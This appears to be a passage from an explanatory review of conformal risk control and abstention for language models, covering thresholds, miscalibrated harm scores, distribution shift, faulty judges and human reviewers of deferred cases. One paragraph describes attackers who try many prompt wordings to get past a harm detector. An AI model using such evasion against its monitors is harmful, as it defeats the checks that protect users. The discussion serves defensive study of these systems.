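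A high AUROC doesn't ensure that a system can meet a strict error target, because meeting one depends on the few answers that look safest. With entropy alone, Ministral could get its error rate on biomedical questions below 15 percent only by answering almost nothing. Phillips and colleagues chose each threshold by the error rate observed on the calibration data, without correcting for chance, and the error rate on new questions was well above the strict targets. Risk control would have prevented most of these overshoots, but the system would have answered very few questions. Adding the probe brought error rates closer to the targets.

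### Should the model learn when to abstain?

Some developers train the model itself to say "I don't know". *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this training with setting a threshold on a separate confidence score. The researchers made both systems answer the same share of questions, because a model that answers only 5 percent can easily look more reliable than one that answers 80 percent.

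A system that answers a fixed share of questions can make fewer errors either by answering more accurately or by choosing better which answers to withhold. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and withholds 25 answers, 20 of them wrong. Of the 75 answers it gives, 20 are wrong, an error rate of 27 percent. If training had first corrected ten of the wrong answers and the model still withheld 25 answers, 20 of them wrong, the error rate would be 10/75, or 13 percent, even though the model had not become better at choosing what to withhold.

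Zhang and colleagues measured both effects for TruthRL, a method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives nothing for abstaining. Averaged over three models and three sets of questions, 84.3 percent of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. A threshold on semantic entropy reached 84.6 percent without any training, and a threshold on token probabilities reached 59.5 percent. TruthRL's advantage over semantic entropy therefore came from answering better.

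Their alternative is to train the model only for accuracy and then apply a threshold to a probe. At the same share of questions answered, this method's average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other methods that train models to abstain. It beat TruthRL in only 17 of 27 comparisons. But an operator can change its threshold at any time, whereas TruthRL answered almost the same share of questions even after it was retrained with different rewards for abstaining.

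### What a poor confidence score costs

The same bad score affects a conformal wrapper and an expected-utility rule differently. In the earlier stream, 40 percent of requests have a 1 percent chance of harm and the rest have a 30 percent chance. Suppose a language model gives each request a probability of harm. One system uses that probability directly in the utility table and acts if it is below 1.6 percent. The other uses it only to rank requests, and has enough labelled data to cap selective risk at 1 percent.

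| Model's probabilities of harm | Average utility, expected-utility rule | Average utility, conformal wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: 1% and 30% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Too low: 0.1% and 1% | −2.68 | 0.56 |
| Too high: 5% and 60% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Random: 0.1% for half of requests, 30% for the rest | −1.08 | 0.52 |

When the probabilities are too low, the expected-utility rule acts on everything, and 18.4 percent of its actions are harmful. The wrapper isn't affected because the ranking is still correct. When the probabilities are random, every group of requests the wrapper could select contains 18.4 percent harm, so it defers them all. A poor score therefore costs the wrapper extra deferrals, while it can cost the expected-utility rule harmful actions. (Probabilities that are too high only make the expected-utility rule defer too often.)

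The wrapper's advantage depends on capping the right risk. With a 5 percent cap per case, a system with random scores would still act on 27 percent of requests, and its average utility would be negative.

The comparison also gives the wrapper labelled data that the expected-utility rule doesn't use. An operator could use the same data to recalibrate the model's probabilities, replacing each one with the frequency of harm among past requests with that score. With plenty of data, the expected-utility rule would then match the wrapper in every row, because recalibration would change the random scores to 18.4 percent and the rule would defer.

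The two still differ when there is little data. A wrapper with 50 labelled requests can't certify a 1 percent cap, so it never acts. If none of 15 past requests with a low score led to harm, a recalibrated rule might estimate the risk as zero and act. A cautious prior would prevent that, but the operator would have to justify the prior.

### What breaks exchangeability

**Changed prompts.** A threshold applies to the kind of question in the calibration set. When Kotte moved thresholds from one data set to another where the average loss was above the target, the system missed its target in 14 of 16 transfers. Updating the threshold after each outcome did no better, but that result is hard to interpret because the update rule, as printed, lowers the required confidence after an error. The system would then answer more often when it should be more cautious.

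Operators can also cause a shift by editing the standing instructions they give the model. Even if the questions stay the same, the answers and their scores can change.

An attacker can try many wordings and keep the one that works. If each wording independently has a 2 percent chance of getting past a detector, 20 attempts give a 33 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Rahman and colleagues let the attacker pick the least detectable of several successful prompts, and their thresholds still met the caps. They call this observed compliance, not a certificate, because a guarantee for one set of attacks doesn't extend to new ones. They excluded attackers who can optimise prompts using the model's internal gradients.

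When an agent takes many steps, each action changes the inputs to later steps, so the fortieth step of a task isn't exchangeable with the first. Small risks also add up. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of causing harm, a 50-step task has a 39 percent chance of at least one harmful action.

An operator can treat a whole task as one case, as in the earlier example of a day's requests, and assign a loss of 1 if anything harmful happens. Whole tasks may be exchangeable even though their steps are not. But a stricter threshold may lead the agent to take different actions, so the operator can't assume that tightening it always lowers the loss. Recorded runs may not show what would have happened after those actions.

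**Model updates.** A new version of a model writes different answers and gives them different scores, so the guarantee for the old threshold no longer holds. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training a model to be more accurate often weakened its confidence signals. Refitting the probe on the new model mostly restored the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The operator can reuse old questions and reference answers, but has to grade the new model's answers before recalibrating.

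**Faulty judges.** Even if the cases are exchangeable, the guarantee only limits the errors that the judge detects. Atabuzzaman and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to label claims about images, and one person checked 372 of the labels and agreed with 86 percent. Human judges also make mistakes. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their own data after finding extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies.

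If a judge accepts 30 percent of a system's wrong answers and never rejects a right one, a measured error rate of 5 percent means a true rate of 7.1 percent. More calibration data with the same judge would not reveal the difference. The problem is worse if the judge and the system are similar models, since both may be confident in the same false answers. An operator can have people check a random sample of the answers the judge accepted, use the results to set an upper limit on the rate of missed errors, and subtract that limit from the target error rate. If the judge misses errors in at most 2 percent of all cases, keeping the true error rate to 5 percent requires keeping the measured rate to 3 percent.

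## Do people who receive a deferred case decide better with sets or with probabilities?

In theory, a person who receives a deferred case should decide better with a calibrated probability than with a prediction set. In experiments, people have done better with sets than with no advice, and often better than with a list of fixed length. But none of the experiments below compares sets with well-calibrated probabilities on the cases a system would defer.

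The running example has mostly assumed that the reviewer sees the truth. A real reviewer reads the request, looks at whatever the system displays, and either approves (acts) or refuses (abstains). The reviewer's time is already spent, so only those two options remain, and approving is better when the chance of harm is below 7.3 percent.

### How much a display could help

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, treat each display as a signal. They calculate the best average score that an ideal user could reach by knowing how often each signal accompanies each outcome. The value of the display is that score minus the best average score the same user could reach by knowing only the base rates. Real people's scores then show how much of that value they capture.

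Suppose half the requests in a reviewer's queue have a 3 percent chance of harm, half have a 30 percent chance, and the reviewer has no information about each request except the display. Without the display, the best policy is to refuse everything, which averages −0.42 units per request. If the display shows calibrated probabilities, an ideal reviewer approves the first half and refuses the second, which averages 0.03, so the display adds about 0.44 units per request. Reviewers who averaged −0.2 with the display would gain about half of that.

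If there are only two labels and the system defers whenever the prediction set contains both, every deferred request comes with the same set, so the set gives the reviewer no new information. With more than two labels, a set can still narrow the options.

The framework scores decisions by expected utility because judging them by their outcomes can mislead. If a reviewer refuses requests that each have a 30 percent chance of harm, 70 percent of those requests will turn out to have been harmless, but approving them would be far worse on average.

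### What a probability adds

A decision-maker can combine calibrated probabilities with any utilities. Suppose a model gives a patient with a skin complaint an 80 percent chance of eczema, 16 percent of psoriasis and 4 percent of melanoma. If missing a melanoma is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the doctor should refer the patient whenever the chance of melanoma is above about 1 percent, so these probabilities justify a referral. A prediction set with a 95 percent target could easily leave out melanoma, and then the doctor would not see the reason to refer. A 99 percent target might include it, but any fixed target suits some decisions better than others.

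A probability is less complete when the reviewer knows something the model doesn't. Suppose the model gives a request a 10 percent chance of harm, and the reviewer phones the requester's employer, who vouches for them. If employers vouch for half of harmless requesters and 5 percent of harmful ones, the chance of harm falls to 1.1 percent, and the reviewer should approve. This calculation assumes that, within each group, the employer's answer is unrelated to the evidence the model used. Otherwise, the reviewer would count some of the evidence twice.

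If the reviewer has no information beyond what an accurate model uses, an organisation could usually automate the decision. Hullman and colleagues note, however, that the organisation may still want a person to decide for liability reasons.

### What people may do with a set

A set doesn't show which of its labels are more probable, so the reviewer needs a strategy for choosing among them. Suppose labels A, B and C have base rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the system displays the set "B or C" with 95 percent coverage. In the first row below, the reviewer also knows this set's track record, which is invented for this example.

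| Strategy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the record of which label was right when this set came up | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Divide 95% among the labels in the set according to their base rates | 5% | 63% | 32% |
| Treat every label in the set as equally probable | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The first reviewer would choose C and the second B, while the third would have no reason to prefer either. The second also mistakes average coverage for the chance that this particular set contains the correct label. According to Hullman and colleagues, people may also extend the set to similar labels, use it to decide where to direct limited attention, or apply the max-min rule. Only the first strategy in the table is sure to do at least as well as ignoring the set.

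The best kind of set therefore depends on the user. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who always recognises the right label if the set contains it, and a guesser who picks from the set at random. With ten labels in every set and 95 percent coverage, the expert would be right 95 percent of the time and the guesser 9.5 percent. Smaller sets with slightly lower coverage would help the guesser but hurt the expert.

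### Sets compared with fixed lists

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a pre-registered trial in which 450 participants did one of three tasks with no help, the model's top three labels, or a conformal set, with 50 participants in each combination. The sets had about the same coverage as the lists of three but were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels. Effect sizes here are differences in mean accuracy divided by the standard deviation across participants.

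| Task | Model's accuracy alone | Effect of sets compared with no help | Effect of sets compared with top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in briefly shown photographs | 83.3% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 67.2% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Types of name in Wikipedia sentences | 91.1% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant. On the Reddit comments, participants were right 59.1 percent of the time with sets and 55.4 percent with the top three. The model alone was more accurate than either group, and it was also more accurate than the participants on the Wikipedia sentences, so letting it decide would have improved accuracy more than giving people sets did.

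The trial doesn't compare sets with probabilities, because Cresswell and colleagues deliberately withheld the model's probabilities and its ranking of the labels. It also provides little evidence about deferred cases, because the sets helped most when they contained a single label, and a system that acts on single-label sets would never send those cases to a person.

### Familiar and unfamiliar images

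*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) came closer to comparing sets with probabilities. In the study, 600 people each labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 labels. They saw either no predictions, the top label with the model's probability for it, the top ten labels with their probabilities, or a conformal set with a target coverage of 95 percent. Three quarters of the images had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which made them unlike the images used for calibration.

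On easy images with these effects, probabilities did better. Accuracy was 89.6 percent with the top label, 85.7 percent with the top ten and 79.5 percent with sets. The hard ones gave a different result:

| Hard images with added effects | No predictions | Top label | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sets, averaging 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Larger sets, averaging 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

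Hullman and colleagues report an advantage for sets of only 4 percentage points on unfamiliar images. That figure matches an average over easy and hard images when sets are compared with the top ten predictions. On the hard images, which a system would be more likely to defer, the advantage was 9 to 21 points.

However, the sets also contained the right label more often than the top-ten lists did. The sets contained it for 90 percent of the hard images, while the lists contained it for 60 percent in the first group and 20 percent in the second. The effects had also made the model's probabilities unreliable, and Zhang and colleagues suggest recalibrating them in later experiments. The result therefore shows that people can do better with a long list that contains the answer than with a short one that often leaves it out. In the second group, people did just as well with no predictions. Each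 row is also based on only ten images.

### Should reviewers have to choose from the set?

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed allowing experts to choose only from a prediction set, and tested this in simulations. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested it with 2,751 people, who made about 194,000 predictions on noisy images with 16 possible labels. One version of the system restricted people to the set, and the other let them pick a label outside it.

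People were more accurate when they had to choose from the prediction set, at every competitive level of coverage. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that people who were free to choose outside the set sometimes found the right label when the set had missed it, but more often got the answer wrong when the set contained the right label. For example, if this freedom corrected 20 answers in 1,000 but caused 40 new errors, accuracy would fall by 2 percentage points.

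Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also choose alpha by how accurate it makes people, instead of fixing it in advance. With their 120 calibration images, only 120 thresholds are possible. They assume that someone who finds the right label in a large set would also find it in any smaller set that contains it. They can then infer from each answer at the middle threshold, right or wrong, what would have happened at about half of the others, so about seven answers give them information on all 120. Nobody can check the assumption for an individual answer, but people were generally more accurate with smaller sets, except on very easy images.

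These participants averaged 76.0 percent accuracy on their own, against 84.8 percent for the classifier, so they had little to gain from overruling it. A reviewer who can phone the requester's employer may get information the classifier lacked, and restricting them to the set could prevent them from using it.

### Letting the person go first

In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), the person first proposes a set of labels. The model then removes labels that look improbable and adds probable ones that the person left out. The method uses one threshold for labels inside the person's set and another for labels outside it. It calibrates the first on past cases in which the person's set contained the true label, and the second on cases in which it didn't.

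In one test on very noisy images, the human sets contained the correct label 80 percent of the time. The method aimed to keep 95 percent of those correct labels and add 70 percent of the ones the human sets had missed. That implies coverage of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 90 percent, which is what Noorani and colleagues found. The average set shrank from 2 labels to 1.49. The model's own sets averaged 1.65 labels for about the same coverage.

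This procedure uses the reviewer's private knowledge, but the experiments don't show that it improves decisions, because nobody used the final sets to make any. The human sets for the images combined labels from several people, and those for a medical test came from a rule-based diagnostic program.

### From paid volunteers to professional reviewers

The participants in all three human experiments were members of the public recruited online, with no specialist knowledge of the cases. A wrong answer cost them at most a small bonus (Zhang and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct label), and every mistake counted equally. Probabilities should help most when some mistakes are much worse than others, which these experiments did not test.

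Professionals may not use probabilities well either. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) notes that people's statistical literacy varies and that both probabilities and prediction intervals can be hard to understand. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested probabilities on law-school admission questions, but compared them with explanations rather than with sets. ChatGPT stated the probabilities in conversation, so they weren't necessarily calibrated.

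A fairer test would give professional reviewers the same deferred cases, with either a prediction set or recalibrated probabilities from the same model. It would score their decisions by a loss that penalizes some errors more than others.

### Coverage among deferred cases

Deferral can also make the coverage figure wrong for the cases a reviewer sees. Suppose a system's sets have 95 percent coverage overall. It handles the easiest 80 percent of cases itself, and its sets for those have 99 percent coverage. The coverage on the deferred cases is then

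(0.95 − 0.8 × 0.99) / 0.2 = 79 percent.

The overall guarantee still holds, but more than one in five of the sets that reach the reviewer omit the correct answer, so a reviewer who had to choose from the set could be right at most 79 percent of the time.

A reviewer who is free to choose a label outside the set may still trust the set too much. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people given conformal sets chose a label from the set at a rate close to the stated coverage. A reviewer who did the same with a stated coverage of 95 percent would choose from the set in 95 percent of cases, although only 79 percent of the sets contained the answer. At least 16 percent of the reviewer's decisions would be wrong.

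Cresswell and colleagues warn that average coverage may not hold for cases with large sets, but it sometimes does. On the unaltered images that Zhang and colleagues used, coverage was 96.1 percent for sets with at most one label and 95.7 percent for all larger sets combined. Their method kept coverage nearly equal by making sets larger for difficult images. When there are only two possible labels, a deferred case's set contains both and can't be wrong, so coverage is below average for the cases that aren't deferred.

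The operator can avoid the problem by calibrating the deferred cases separately, as with any group specified in advance. The reviewer then gets an accurate coverage figure, but the sets will usually be larger and so less helpful in narrowing the options.

A fully calibrated probability doesn't need this correction if the system uses only that probability to decide whether to defer. Suppose it defers every request with a probability of harm between 1.6 and 80 percent. It then defers all the requests rated at 10 percent, and 10 percent of them are harmful. If the system also uses other signals, such as disagreement between several answers, more than 10 percent of the deferred requests with that rating may be harmful, and the operator would have to recalibrate the probabilities on deferred cases as well.
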